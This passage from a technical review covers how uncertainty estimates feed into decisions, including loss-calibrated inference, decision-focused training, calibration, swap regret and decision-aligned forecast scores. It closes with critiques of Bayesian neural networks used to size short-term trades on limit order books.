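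Lacoste-Julien and colleagues tested loss calibration on 100 simulated classification datasets with 15 training points each, using Gaussian processes instead of neural networks. They measured excess loss on a scale from 0 for the exact posterior's decisions to 1 for the opposite decisions. When the loss from a miss was about five times that from a false alarm, loss calibration reduced the excess loss of a Laplace approximation from 0.0099 to 0.0084. Expectation propagation, a more accurate approximation that does not use the losses, had an excess loss of 0.0011. When the loss from a miss was 19 times as large, the excess loss was 0.1891 for the Laplace approximation, 0.1890 after loss calibration and 0.0033 for expectation propagation. In these tests, a more accurate posterior approximation reduced excess loss far more than loss calibration did.

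Cobb and colleagues brought the method to neural networks with Monte Carlo dropout. The training loss is the usual one plus a penalty for each example,

−log Σ_c u(h, c) p(c | x, w)

where h is the currently best label for that example, c runs over the possible labels and w is a draw of the weights. On handwritten digits, with extra utility for recognising 3s and 8s, the method made little difference when the training labels were correct. When half the labels were random, it achieved the highest utility. The common alternative, giving important classes more weight in the loss, overfitted the wrong labels and did worse than no adjustment.

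Their largest test labelled every pixel in street scenes, with higher utility for pedestrians, cyclists and cars. They trained on 367 images and tested on 233.

| Network | Utility of the most probable label | Utility of the Bayes act |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dropout | 0.619 | 0.676 |
| Extra weight on important classes | 0.633 | 0.682 |
| Loss-calibrated | 0.652 | 0.685 |

Choosing labels by expected utility raised the standard network's score by 0.057 but lowered its accuracy by three percentage points. Loss-calibrated training then added only 0.009 to the score. All three networks averaged over dropout samples, so the experiment does not show whether one ordinary network would have gained as much from the same decision rule.

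*Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks* (Vadera, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) makes the idea easier to use by correcting the predictive distribution after inference, so the correction works with any approximation to the posterior. *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making* (2022) adapts the method that performed best in the 2011 comparison. *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design for Decision-Making* (2024) also considers decisions when choosing which data to collect.

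### Training for the decision

Decision-focused learning drops the posterior and trains the model on the cost of the actions it leads to. With training pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), a cost function and a*(x; w) for the best action under the model's forecast, it looks for the weights w that minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ cost(a*(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

Liu illustrates the motive with a driver choosing between a road with a fixed cost of 1 and another whose cost depends on conditions x. The best choice switches from one road to the other at about x = 1. A straight line fitted by least squares predicts the costs well but puts the switching point at x = 4, so the driver takes the wrong road whenever x is between about 1 and 4. A line that fits the costs much worse can put the switching point in the right place.

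The cost function determines how much of the forecast a decision requires. When the cost is linear in the uncertain quantity, as in this example, Liu shows that the conditional mean is enough for a one-off choice, without error bars. Setting a single reserve requires one quantile. When several products or regions share resources, there may be no single number per item that leads to the best decision, in which case the decision-maker needs the whole distribution.

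Training on the decision loss is difficult in problems like the driver's, because a small change in the weights usually leaves the action unchanged. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so researchers have to substitute a smoother loss. The decision loss also discards information, because it gives the same score to every forecast that leads to the same action.

*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) compares decision-focused training, which fits a model to minimise the loss from its decisions, with fitting by maximum likelihood and then optimising. If the model family contains the true distribution and data are plentiful, maximum likelihood gives lower regret, the extra loss compared with the best possible action, across the whole distribution of regret as well as on average. If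 the family does not contain the true distribution, decision-focused training does at least as well in the limit of infinite data, but the regret of both methods may never fall to zero.

Their simulations agreed with the theory even with 10 to 50 observations. In one, a seller of five products lost 5 for each item it was short and 1 for each surplus item. Fitting first was the best method when the model had the right standard deviations and the worst when it had the wrong ones, and the ranking changed gradually as the error grew. The same reversal appeared in a portfolio problem. But these simulations probably overstate the disadvantage of fitting first with a modern forecaster, because a variance head or a recalibration step would correct this kind of fixed error in the standard deviation.

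Newer work is consistent with this. *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize* (2026) interprets earlier theory for linear costs as suggesting that decision-focused methods are useful mainly under misspecification. *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (2026) tested this on simulated transport problems by making the true costs increasingly non-linear while every method used a linear model. Training on the decision the model would actually produce did about as well as training on a loss less closely matched to that decision in the easiest case, and better in harder ones, even though its predictions were less accurate.

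Forecasting first and optimising afterwards remains the dominant approach in many applications, according to *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2026). One reason to keep the steps separate is that costs change. A network trained for a 19-to-1 cost ratio needs retraining when shortages become more expensive, whereas an operator with a full predictive distribution can read off a higher quantile. Shahroudi and colleagues note that weather services cannot list all the decisions their forecasts will inform. None of the experiments above compared a loss-calibrated Bayesian network with an ordinary network trained on the pinball loss at the right quantile, which is the obvious alternative for the grid operator.

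## When better calibration gives better decisions

Separating forecasting from decision-making works well only if users can safely act on the forecasts they receive. Calibration is one guarantee that they can. Let v be a forecast probability of rain and q(v) the share of rainy days among days with that forecast. The forecaster is calibrated if q(v) = v for every v. On days with forecast v, action a has expected utility u(a, q(v)), but the user, who knows only the forecast, calculates u(a, v). For a calibrated forecaster the two are equal, so the action with the highest calculated utility is also the best one for every v, and therefore on average. This holds for any utility function.

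Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, state the result only as a comparison among policies that turn forecasts into actions. A user who also looks at a barometer may do better, and so may a user with a more informative forecaster, even a miscalibrated one.

### A calibrated forecast can cost more

Suppose the chance of rain is 90% on a quarter of days and 10% on the rest, so it rains on 30% of days overall. Forecaster A says 30% every day and is calibrated. Forecaster B can tell the two kinds of day apart but exaggerates, saying 100% or 0%. An ideal forecaster says 90% or 10%.

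Users can pay for protection against rain, and they follow the same threshold rule as the operator who pays a factory to shut down. If protection costs 0.2 of the loss, A's user buys it every day and pays 0.2 a day. B's user buys it on a quarter of days, which costs 0.05 a day on average, and suffers the loss on a tenth of the other days, which adds 0.075 for a total of 0.125. The table gives the average daily cost as a share of the loss.

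| Cost of protection | A (always 30%) | B (100% or 0%) | Ideal (90% or 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0875 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.3125 | 0.3 |

B is as good as the ideal forecaster whenever protection costs between 0.1 and 0.9 of the loss, because a user would leave the umbrella at home at either 0% or 10% and take it at either 90% or 100%. Miscalibration leads to worse decisions only when the stated and true probabilities fall on opposite sides of the user's threshold. It is also easier to fix than A's fault, because recalibration would change B's 100% to 90% and 0% to 10% but can't improve A's forecasts, which are already calibrated.

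In *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, Feng, Qian and Tang (2025) measure such differences by the informativeness gap, the largest advantage one forecaster has over another across all decisions of a standard size. Two forecasters can each have a positive gap over the other. Among protection decisions, B's largest advantage over A is 0.15 of the loss per day, when protection costs 0.3. A's largest advantage over B is 0.075, when protection costs almost nothing.

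Feng and colleagues give an example of a slightly miscalibrated forecaster who is never worse than a calibrated one. It rains on half of days, and the calibrated forecaster always says 50%. The miscalibrated one correctly says 0% or 100% on 99% of days, and on the remaining days says 49% when the chance is 51%, or the reverse. They add that a forecaster who says 1% on every dry day and 99% on every wet one can do worse than the constant 50%. This appears to be a mistake, because that forecaster's users always act correctly at decision thresholds between 1% and 99%, and at more extreme thresholds they act as they would on a forecast of 50%.

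### Calibration for one decision

Full calibration is hard to achieve when the outcome has many categories. Kiyani and colleagues cite a result that the data needed to recalibrate a forecaster without harming its accuracy grows exponentially with the number of categories. Zhao and colleagues proposed a weaker condition in 2021, called decision calibration, which depends on the decision. In the slightly stronger version that Kiyani and colleagues use, every action a must satisfy

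E[1{the forecast v leads to action a} × (Y − v)] = 0

where Y is the outcome, coded as 1 or 0 for a yes-or-no event. On the days when the user takes action a, the average forecast must therefore match the average outcome. The cost that users expect from each action then equals the cost they incur. B fails this test when protection costs 0.2, because B's user expects to pay 0.05 a day and pays 0.125, despite taking the best action every time. A forecast can thus lead to the right actions and still wreck a budget.

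Decision calibration can hold for one user and fail for another. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance of rain on half of days and 15% on the other half, but the true chances are 15% and 5% respectively. If protection costs 0.2, the user never buys it. The average forecast is 10% and it rains on 10% of days, so the forecaster is decision-calibrated for this user and the mix-up does no harm. If protection costs 0.1, the user buys it on the wrong days and pays 0.125 a day on average.

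There are two ways to measure the harm to this second user:

- U-calibration, which Kleinberg and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares the user with someone who acts on the best fixed forecast. Someone who ignored the daily forecasts would pay 0.1, so the user loses 0.025.
- Swap regret compares the user with someone who replaces each action by whichever action would have been best on the days when the user took it. Reversing every choice would cost 0.075, so the swap regret is 0.05.

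A forecaster is calibrated exactly when no decision-maker who trusts the forecasts has any swap regret, as Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*. Hu and Wu's calibration decision loss is the largest swap regret over all decisions with utilities between 0 and 1, and it is at most twice the expected calibration error. B's expected calibration error is 0.1, so a user who trusts B's forecasts has a swap regret of at most 0.2 in any of these decisions. A's calibration error is zero, so A's user has no swap regret, but still pays 0.075 a day more than B's user when protection costs 0.2.

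This measure cannot be estimated reliably from data. Suppose a calibrated forecaster issues probabilities spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, no two of them alike. Since each forecast appears only once in a record of past days, someone with hindsight could map it to the outcome that followed. For a user with squared-error losses, the swap regret computed from the record is therefore at least 1/9, however long the record is, although the true regret is zero.

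Bairaktari and colleagues prove that this problem affects every measure that limits the losses of users who act on the exact forecast. They propose that users round the forecast to a grid before acting, with a spacing that depends on how miscalibrated the forecaster is. For T observations from a calibrated forecaster, they bound the error of their measure by a multiple of log T/√T, whereas a binned calibration error is off by around 1/T^(1/3). If the constant factors were equal, the new bound would be smaller only beyond about 24 million observations. In most of their experiments, however, estimates of their measure varied less than those of other measures.

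### Acting on partly calibrated forecasts

Even when swap regret is zero, someone may be able to use the forecasts better. Suppose a forecaster says 2% on half of days and 6% on the other half, protection costs 0.07, and the true chances of rain are 8% and 0% respectively. The forecaster is decision-calibrated, since the user never buys protection and it rains on 4% of days, which matches the average forecast. The user pays 0.04 a day on average, while someone who bought protection whenever the forecast was 2% would pay 0.035. But a user who knows only that the forecaster is decision-calibrated has no reason to try that rule, which would do worse in most worlds.

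Kiyani and colleagues make this argument precise by looking for the policy with the best worst case. They describe a calibration guarantee as a set of test functions h, each of which must satisfy E[h(v)(Y − v)] = 0. Many different worlds, meaning functions q(v) for the true chances, are compatible with a given set of tests. The cautious rule chooses the policy whose expected utility is highest in the least favourable of these worlds:

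maxₐ min_q E[u(a(v), q(v))]

With no tests, the rule is to ignore the forecast and prepare for the worst, while with every possible test the forecaster is fully calibrated and the rule is to trust the forecast. Kiyani and colleagues prove that caution disappears entirely once the tests include those for decision calibration, rather than decreasing gradually as tests accumulate, and that adding further tests doesn't bring it back. One forecaster can pass the tests for several users at once, and each of them can then trust the forecast.

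Weaker guarantees lead to more cautious behaviour. If a forecaster is only known to be right on average within each of several bins, the cautious rule is to act on the bin's average forecast. With a single bin, the user ignores the daily forecasts and acts on the overall average every day. This discards all the information an informative forecaster provides about individual days, which seems too great a loss outside safety-critical uses.

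Ordinary training guarantees that a network's forecast errors are uncorrelated with its forecasts, provided the network has a linear last layer and is trained to a stationary point of the squared error. Kiyani and colleagues derived the cautious rule for this guarantee and tested it with an ordinary two-layer network on two datasets. In one, a bike-sharing company chooses a low, normal or high staffing level, and in the other, an investor chooses how much to put into Californian housing. They compared the rules' average utility on ordinary test data and in two artificial scenarios, each the worst case for one of the rules but still compatible with the guarantee.

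| Dataset | Test conditions | Trusting the forecast | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bikes | Ordinary | 0.474 | 0.463 |
| Bikes | Worst case for the cautious rule | 0.402 | 0.410 |
| Bikes | Worst case for trusting | 0.393 | 0.412 |
| Housing | Ordinary | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Housing | Worst case for the cautious rule | 0.160 | 0.164 |
| Housing | Worst case for trusting | 0.155 | 0.166 |

For the bike company, the cautious rule does worse than trusting the forecast by 0.011 in ordinary conditions and better by 0.019 in the worst case for trusting it. The company would therefore have to expect that worst case more than a third of the time for caution to be the better choice, and the housing investor nearly half the time. Real shifts are unlikely to be as unfavourable as scenarios designed to hurt one particular rule. The experiments agree with the theory but give little reason to adopt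 the cautious rule.

### The costs that a score assumes

A forecaster often has to choose between models without knowing who will use them or what their costs are. Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, ask when a general-purpose score would make the same choice as the users. They call a score M decision-aligned with a family of decisions if there is a weighting π over the possible costs θ such that, for any outcomes y,

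h(M(f, y)) = ∫ cost_θ(f, y) π(θ) dθ

where f stands for the forecasts, cost_θ is the cost of acting on them, and h is an increasing function. They prove that this is the same as requiring the score to rank all forecasts, including ties, exactly as the weighted average cost does.

In the simplest family, a user acts or doesn't act on the probability of an event. A false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c. The rain problem belongs to this family, with c as the cost of protection. Schneider and colleagues use a known result that three common scores are averages of such costs, each with its own weighting:

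- The Brier score weights all values of c equally.
- Accuracy counts only c = 0.5, where misses and false alarms cost the same.
- The negative log-likelihood has weights of 1/(c(1 − c)), which grow without limit as c approaches 0 or 1.

They consider all three weightings pathological, since a miss usually costs more than a false alarm but not infinitely more. They propose using an explicit weighting instead, which they call a prior, and taking the resulting average cost as the score. Their default for c is a beta distribution that peaks at 0.1. Its middle 90% runs from 0.033 to 0.364, which corresponds to a miss costing between 1.7 and 29 times as much as a false alarm. This range includes the grid operator's ratio of 19 to 1.

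The three rain forecasters show how much the weighting can matter. Lower scores are better in every column.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Brier score | Negative log-likelihood | Average cost under the proposed prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (always 30%) | 0 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.108 |
| B (100% or 0%) | 0.10 | 0.10 | Infinite | 0.067 |
| Ideal (90% or 10%) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.058 |

The log-likelihood ranks B last because it gives unlimited weight to users whose protection is almost free, and a forecast of 0% is a serious mistake for them. Calibration error does not distinguish A from the ideal forecaster, but the Brier score gives the same ranking as the proposed score. The word "pathological" seems harsh for a score whose only fault is that it assumes nothing about costs.

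No weighting can align calibration error with the costs of decisions. Moving one day's forecast from 22% to 28% reduces the calibration error if the other forecasts in the bin are too low, and increases it if they are too high. But the cost to that day's user depends only on that day's forecast and outcome. Schneider and colleagues prove that a score must also treat each day independently to be aligned with any decision whose costs add up day by day. Maximum calibration error, which is the error in the worst bin, fails for the same reason, as do two scores that test whether the uncertain forecasts are the ones that turn out wrong.

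For numerical outcomes, they consider the abstention problem from the previous section, in which the user pays the squared error if the predictive variance σ² is at most λ and the fixed cost λ otherwise. Suppose the weighting is ε/λ² and all variances and abstention costs are above some small number ε. The weighted cost for a forecast with mean μ is then

∫ from ε to σ² of λ (ε/λ²) dλ + (y − μ)² ∫ from σ² to ∞ of (ε/λ²) dλ = ε log(σ²/ε) + ε (y − μ)²/σ²

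This is the Gaussian log-likelihood score multiplied by 2ε, plus a constant. The log-likelihood therefore suits users who lose very little by abstaining. Without the lower limit ε, the first integral is infinite and the alignment fails. The mean squared error suits users who never abstain.

None of the usual scores suits the task of choosing the best k items from a list, because they count every item and the user's result depends only on the chosen ones. Schneider and colleagues propose separate scores for selection. For numerical outcomes, their score is the average of y − γσ² over the chosen items, where y is the outcome, γ is the user's aversion to risk and σ² is the forecaster's stated variance. A forecaster could therefore improve the score by understating every variance. The paper's general proof that the proposed scores are proper cannot cover this case, and the score looks unsafe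 for comparing models that may be overconfident.

### The benchmark

Schneider and colleagues then tested whether the models with the best scores are the ones users would prefer. They trained ten classifiers and ten regression models on five datasets each, with 100 repeats of five-fold cross-validation. The models ranged from linear regression and random forests to a deep ensemble, but none was a neural network with an explicit posterior over its weights. For each repeat, they ranked the models by each score and by the utility of the resulting decisions, and compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ. This is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so a τ of 0.8 means the rankings agree on 90% of pairs.

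The table gives the lowest and highest of the five datasets' median τ values.

| Decision | Proposed score for that decision | Negative log-likelihood | Brier score or squared error | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act or not | 0.58 to 0.80 | 0.50 to 0.69 | 0.45 to 0.72 | 0.16 to 0.61 |
| Choose the likeliest k | −0.11 to 1.00 | −0.24 to 0.55 | −0.24 to 0.63 | −0.29 to 0.43 |
| Predict or abstain | 0.33 to 0.92 | −0.48 to 0.81 | 0.03 to 0.84 | −0.08 to 0.44 |
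| Choose k, averse to risk | 0.81 to 0.96 | −0.18 to 0.72 | 0.24 to 0.70 | −0.53 to 0.34 |

The proposed scores had an advantage because the costs in the test came from the same priors as the scores, yet they beat the ordinary proper scores only modestly on act-or-not decisions. The difference was larger for decisions about abstaining. On a wine-quality dataset, the log-likelihood tended to rank the models in the wrong order, with a τ of −0.48, against 0.66 for the proposed score. A forecaster who expects users to abstain on difficult cases should not choose a model by log-likelihood alone.

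Performance at choosing the k most likely items was hard to predict with any score. On three of the five datasets, the proposed score's median was 0.24 or lower. The prior gives more weight to choosing only the top few per cent. In a small test set that is a handful of items, so luck probably decides much of the result.

Schneider and colleagues reran the tests with costs drawn from other distributions to check how much the priors mattered. For act-or-not decisions, they moved the distribution's peak from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, where false alarms cost far more than misses. The proposed score's agreement fell slightly but remained among the best. In a further test with several classes, the proposed score only tied with the Brier score.

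### Wind, credit and loans

Three case studies used real payoffs instead of costs drawn from a prior, which makes them a fairer test. In the first, the owner of a Belgian wind farm sells electricity a day ahead and settles any difference between the bid and the actual output at the balancing price. The income for an hour is

day-ahead price × bid + balancing price × (output − bid)

The owner bids the expected output plus or minus √(α − variance), depending on which price looks likely to be higher. α is a fixed limit on risk, and the rule can result in no bid when the variance is too high. Schneider and colleagues trained the ten regression models on data from June to November 2024. They tested the models on December data and resampled the month's 31 days 100 times to see how much the results varied.

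| Score | Median τ with income | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | −0.24 | −0.51 to 0.12 |
| Negative log-likelihood | −0.16 | −0.47 to 0.25 |
| Squared error | 0.09 | −0.47 to 0.64 |
| Proposed score for abstaining | 0.16 | −0.16 to 0.38 |
| Proposed score for choosing k | 0.16 | −0.11 to 0.42 |

(The paper labels the last two with the symbols of its classification scores, presumably by mistake.)

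Schneider and colleagues describe the alignment of their scores as the strongest and most stable. But all of these ranges include zero, and a τ of 0.16 means that a score and the income ranked only 58% of pairs of models in the same order. One month at one wind farm cannot show that any of the scores predicts income. The bidding rule may partly explain the weak agreement. When a model predicts a lower variance, the owner bids further from the expected output, so the income depends on price movements as well as on the quality of the wind forecast.

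The second case study covered credit approval on two datasets. A default cost the lender 75% of the credit line, and turning away a good customer cost the lost profit, so every customer had a different threshold. The proposed act-or-not score agreed best with the lender's results, even though the thresholds in one dataset were very different from the score's prior. In the third case study, a lender spent a budget of 15,000 on the loans most likely to be repaid, from a pool of poorly rated borrowers. The proposed selection score came second. The case studies therefore support the proposed scores more strongly for yes-or-no decisions than for forecasts of quantities, although the ordinary proper scores were already reasonable for yes-or-no decisions.

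### Fitting a score to known payoffs

A forecaster with a record of past payoffs can learn the weighting from the data. Shahroudi and colleagues start from a weighted version of the CRPS,

∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² w(x) dx

where w(x) is larger for the outcomes that matter more to the user. A small neural network learns the weighting by trying to match the score to the payoff for each past forecast. The network can only apply the same increasing function to forecasts and outcomes, and then rescale the result. They prove that these restrictions keep the score proper.

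They tested it on a seafood distributor that decides each month how much tuna to buy before knowing the demand. Rank agreement between the score and monthly profit (Kendall's τ on test data) rose from 0.15 with the ordinary CRPS to 0.73 with the learned score, averaged over two subsets of the data. The improvement was much larger in one subset (from −0.22 to 0.70) than in the other (from 0.51 to 0.79). These figures compare individual months, not competing models, so they show that the learned score can separate profitable months from unprofitable ones, which is not quite the same as choosing the best forecaster.

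The grid operator knows the form of its cost and is unsure only about the price of a shortage, so it can use a simpler method and average the cost over the plausible prices. Among the three forecasters compared earlier, the ordinary CRPS ranked the overconfident one above the cautious one, because it also counts quantile levels that would be the right choice only if an idle gigawatt cost more than a missing one. Suppose the operator thinks a missing gigawatt is equally likely to cost 19 or 99 times as much as an idle one. Averaging the costs from the previous section gives 11.2 for the overconfident forecaster, 8.6 for the cautious one and 5.2 for the correct one, so the operator should prefer the cautious forecaster to the overconfident one.

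## Sizing short-term trades by model uncertainty

Financial exchanges are convenient for testing whether uncertainty estimates improve decisions, because they record the payoffs of millions of trades. A limit order book is an exchange's current list of unaccepted offers to buy or sell something at stated prices. The highest price a buyer offers is always below the lowest price a seller asks, and the gap is called the spread. Most order book forecasters predict the mid-price, halfway between these two prices, a few seconds or order book events ahead.

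A posterior over weights is unlikely to improve the sizing of short-term trades much. Uncertainty about the mean return adds very little variance to a trade held for seconds, and training on millions of examples reduces that uncertainty further.

### Trading only on confident forecasts

Zhang, Zohren and Roberts (2018), in *BDLOB*, believe they were the first to apply a Bayesian neural network to order books. They used 134 million quotes from 2017 for five London shares (Lloyds, Barclays, Tesco, BT and Vodafone), with six months for training, three for validation and three for testing. Their network combines convolutional layers with an LSTM and estimates the probability that the price will rise, fall or stay the same. They applied dropout at a rate of 0.2 after the convolutional layers, used the same dropout mask at every time step, and averaged 100 passes per forecast.

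Dropout slightly improved the forecasts, raising the area under the curve (AUC) from 0.803 to 0.811. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a true case above a false one. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to reduced overfitting. If so, ordinary dropout, switched off for forecasting, might have done as well without the 100 passes.

They then simulated three trading strategies:

- The plain strategy buys when a rise is the most probable outcome, sells short when a fall is, and holds until the network predicts the opposite move.
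- The threshold strategy does the same but opens a position only if the highest probability is above 0.7.
- The Bayesian strategy applies that threshold to the average of the 100 passes. It trades 1.5 times the normal size if the predictive entropy is below 0.1 and half the normal size if it is above 0.9. It also waits for the entropy to fall below 0.9 before closing a position.

Both filtered strategies made substantially more than the plain one, and the Bayesian strategy made the most, at a similar level of risk. The probability threshold needs no posterior, so only the gap between the two filtered strategies can be evidence for the Bayesian part, and it is doubtful that the sizing rule produced that gap.

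Predictive entropy is −Σ p log p, computed from the averaged probabilities. If the highest of three probabilities is 0.7, the entropy is greatest when the other two are 0.15 each, and it is then 0.82 in natural logarithms. If Zhang and colleagues used natural logarithms, as most software does, no trade that passed the 0.7 threshold could have an entropy above 0.9, and the strategy never opened a half-size position. The larger size would apply only when the highest probability was about 98% or more, and they report that changing this cutoff made little difference to profit or risk. That leaves the exit rule as the likely source of the extra profit. (With logarithms to base 2, half-size trades would occur at probabilities below about 0.8.)

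Two other results suggest that weight uncertainty contributed little. Zhang and colleagues also tried mutual information, which isolates the epistemic part, and found that total entropy gave more consistent information. When they used concrete dropout to learn the dropout rates in some of the convolutional layers, all the rates moved towards zero. At a rate of zero, every pass is identical and the epistemic uncertainty disappears.

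They chose the cutoffs from plots of profit and risk at different values, but do not say whether those plots used the validation months. If the plots used the test months, the reported profits are too high, especially for the Bayesian strategy, which has three cutoffs to tune instead of one.

The simulation also assumes that every trade happens at the mid-price with no transaction costs. Zhang and colleagues defend this by arguing that most high-frequency firms are market makers, who post their own offers and so avoid paying the spread. They divide each day's profit by the volume traded, which in effect gives the cost per share at which the strategy would break even. This is useful, but it favours a strategy that makes a few good trades over one that earns more in total.

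### Scaling positions by predicted variance

Spears and colleagues replaced these cutoffs with the earlier rule of making each position proportional to the predicted price change divided by its variance. They applied it to Eurodollar futures, contracts on the interest rate of dollar bank deposits. Using 2018 data on nine contracts, they recorded all nine prices whenever one of them had moved by at least 0.1 basis points (0.001 percentage points). The network used the last 100 records to forecast the next one.

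It output nine means μ and a triangular matrix L that defines the noise covariance through Σ⁻¹ = LLᵀ. Training minimised

−2 Σᵢ log lᵢᵢ + (y − μ)ᵀ LLᵀ (y − μ)

where lᵢᵢ are the diagonal entries of L. This is the Gaussian head's loss for several outcomes at once. Thirty passes with 10% dropout supplied the epistemic covariance, which they added to the average noise covariance. Sixty passes made a negligible difference to the trading results.

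They retrained the networks each month on all earlier data and tested them on August to December. A strategy traded only when the predicted change was at least 0.1 basis points. The fixed-size strategy bought or sold one unit, and the other three set the trade size by dividing the predicted change by a measure of variance. The table gives Sharpe ratios for the five months combined, before costs. "Independent" networks treat the noise in the nine contracts as uncorrelated.

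| Network | Fixed size | Recent volatility | Predicted noise | Noise plus dropout variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers, independent | 1.40 | 1.29 | 1.42 | 1.44 |
| Two hidden layers, full covariance | 1.38 | 1.25 | 1.39 | 1.42 |
| Convolutional and LSTM, independent | 1.27 | 1.24 | 1.37 | 1.38 |
| Convolutional and LSTM, full covariance | 1.26 | 1.27 | 1.42 | 1.41 |

Adding the dropout variance changed the Sharpe ratio by between −0.01 and +0.03. Sizing trades by predicted noise had a larger effect, at least in the convolutional networks, where it raised the ratio by 0.10 and 0.16 over fixed sizes. In every network, it also gave a higher ratio than sizing by recent volatility, the usual stand-in for risk. The useful component was therefore the variance head, which predicts the noise and can be added to any ordinary network.

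The monthly results are less consistent. Sizing by total uncertainty beat fixed sizes in 11 of the 20 combinations of month and network, lost in eight and tied in one. It won with all four networks in August and November, the two months with the lowest Sharpe ratios, and lost with all four in October. Five months of data are too few to tell whether differences of this size are real.

Spears and colleagues did not test scaling positions by the predicted change alone, without the variance, but their linear Bayesian baseline comes close to this. Its noise covariance is constant, so its predictive variance changes only through uncertainty about its coefficients. With 901 coefficients per contract and several million examples, this uncertainty adds less than a thousandth to the variance on average, and the positions are in effect proportional to the predicted change. This sizing did not generally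 improve on fixed sizes. The neural networks' gain therefore probably comes from modeling noise that varies with the state of the market.

The Sharpe ratios of the strategies that used uncertainty varied by less than 1.8% across three dropout rates. The spread from Monte Carlo dropout depends heavily on the rate, so this small variation is consistent with the spread having little effect on the positions. Spears and colleagues also left out a strategy that used only epistemic uncertainty, because the dropout estimate was sometimes so close to zero that the sizing rule produced absurdly large bets.

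Underestimating the variance can greatly slow the growth of an investor's wealth. Spears (2024) notes in *Topics in Bayesian machine learning for finance* that the same ratio of mean to variance appears in the Kelly criterion, which maximises long-run growth. If an investor bets a fraction f of their wealth on an asset with excess return μ and variance σ², their wealth grows at about fμ − f²σ²/2 above the risk-free rate. This rate is highest at f = μ/σ² and falls to zero at twice that fraction. An investor who estimates the variance at half its true value therefore doubles the bet and gives up all growth above the risk-free rate.

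### Profits smaller than the spread

Spears and colleagues tested their strategies at trading costs that rose in steps of 0.005 basis points per unit traded, charged only on changes in position. The convolutional network with uncertainty had the highest Sharpe ratio at most cost levels, and its lead was widest at mid-range costs. At 0.06 basis points, every strategy lost money.

The median spread on these contracts was 0.5 basis points. A trader who accepts the best price on offer pays about half the spread relative to the mid-price, or 0.25 basis points, which is four times the cost at which the last strategy failed. The smallest predicted change that triggered a trade was 0.1 basis points, less than the 0.25 basis point cost of trading.

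Spears and colleagues acknowledge the gap and suggest that the forecasts could help a firm that is already trading for other reasons, such as a market maker deciding which of its offers to withdraw. This is plausible, but other traders choose when to accept those offers, and they are more likely to do so when the price is about to move against the market maker. Neither this study nor *BDLOB* simulates this behavior. Spears's thesis reprints the Eurodollar figures unchanged and still leaves realistic costs to future work.

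### Confidence without dropout

Magris, Shabani and Iosifidis (2022), in *Bayesian Bilinear Neural Network for Predicting the Mid-price Dynamics*, compared Monte Carlo dropout with a Bayesian version that used factorised variational inference, a better-founded approximation. They trained a small one-layer network in four ways to predict the direction of the mid-price over the next ten events, using about 4.5 million events from five Helsinki shares over ten trading days in June 2010. The dropout and Bayesian versions both averaged 50 draws. For each class (rise, fall or no change), the F1 score combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of true cases that the network finds. The table gives the average over the three classes.

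| Training method | Accuracy | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational inference | 77.4% | 0.636 | 0.726 |
| Adam (ordinary training) | 77.2% | 0.619 | 0.702 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 68.7% | 0.522 | 0.669 |
| Adam with Monte Carlo dropout | 63.8% | 0.495 | 0.659 |

The price did not change in 67% of the test cases, so always predicting no change would have been more accurate than dropout. Magris and colleagues judge dropout unsuitable for the task. The network's size may be the cause, since switching off a tenth of the connections in a single layer made its predictions almost random. For 72% of the inputs, each of the three outcomes was predicted by at least one of the 50 passes. Zhang and colleagues did not have this problem with a much deeper network.

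Variational inference was slightly better than ordinary training on most measures, but averaging over 50 draws contributed nothing. All 50 draws predicted the same class on 96% of the inputs, and a typical single draw was as accurate as the average. Any advantage must therefore come from the way the method trains the network.

Magris and colleagues argue that the Bayesian version's real benefit is showing when to doubt a forecast. In their example, 43 of 50 draws predicted a price rise, but the averaged probabilities were 32%, 32% and 35%, so the forecast was close to a guess. They say an investor using Adam's forecasts would not see this. That seems wrong, because a network trained with Adam also outputs three probabilities, and its calibration error in their tests was 0.040, against 0.035 for the Bayesian version. The Bayesian probabilities also did not separate right forecasts from wrong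 ones very well. The average probability of the predicted class was 55% when the prediction was right and 52% when it was wrong. Magris and colleagues leave it to later research to find out whether any of this would improve trading.

Newer order-book work tends to estimate uncertainty from one pass of a network with fixed weights. In *UQ-LOB*, Edward Manoharan, Baltakys and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 5.2 billion events for seven cryptocurrencies on the Kraken exchange, from November 2025 to February 2026. It outputs a normal distribution for the price change over the next 5, 10 or 15 seconds. Its input includes the latest 512 events and 15 earlier windows whose outcomes are already known, so it can adjust to current conditions without retraining. A second version outputs the probabilities of a rise, a fall or no change.

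They ranked the Gaussian forecasts by |μ|/σ and the class forecasts by their highest probability, then scored the most confident tenth. Each score is the average of the F1 for rises and the F1 for falls.

| Seconds ahead | Normal forecast, all cases | Normal forecast, top tenth | Class forecast, all cases | Class forecast, top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
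| 15 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.52 |

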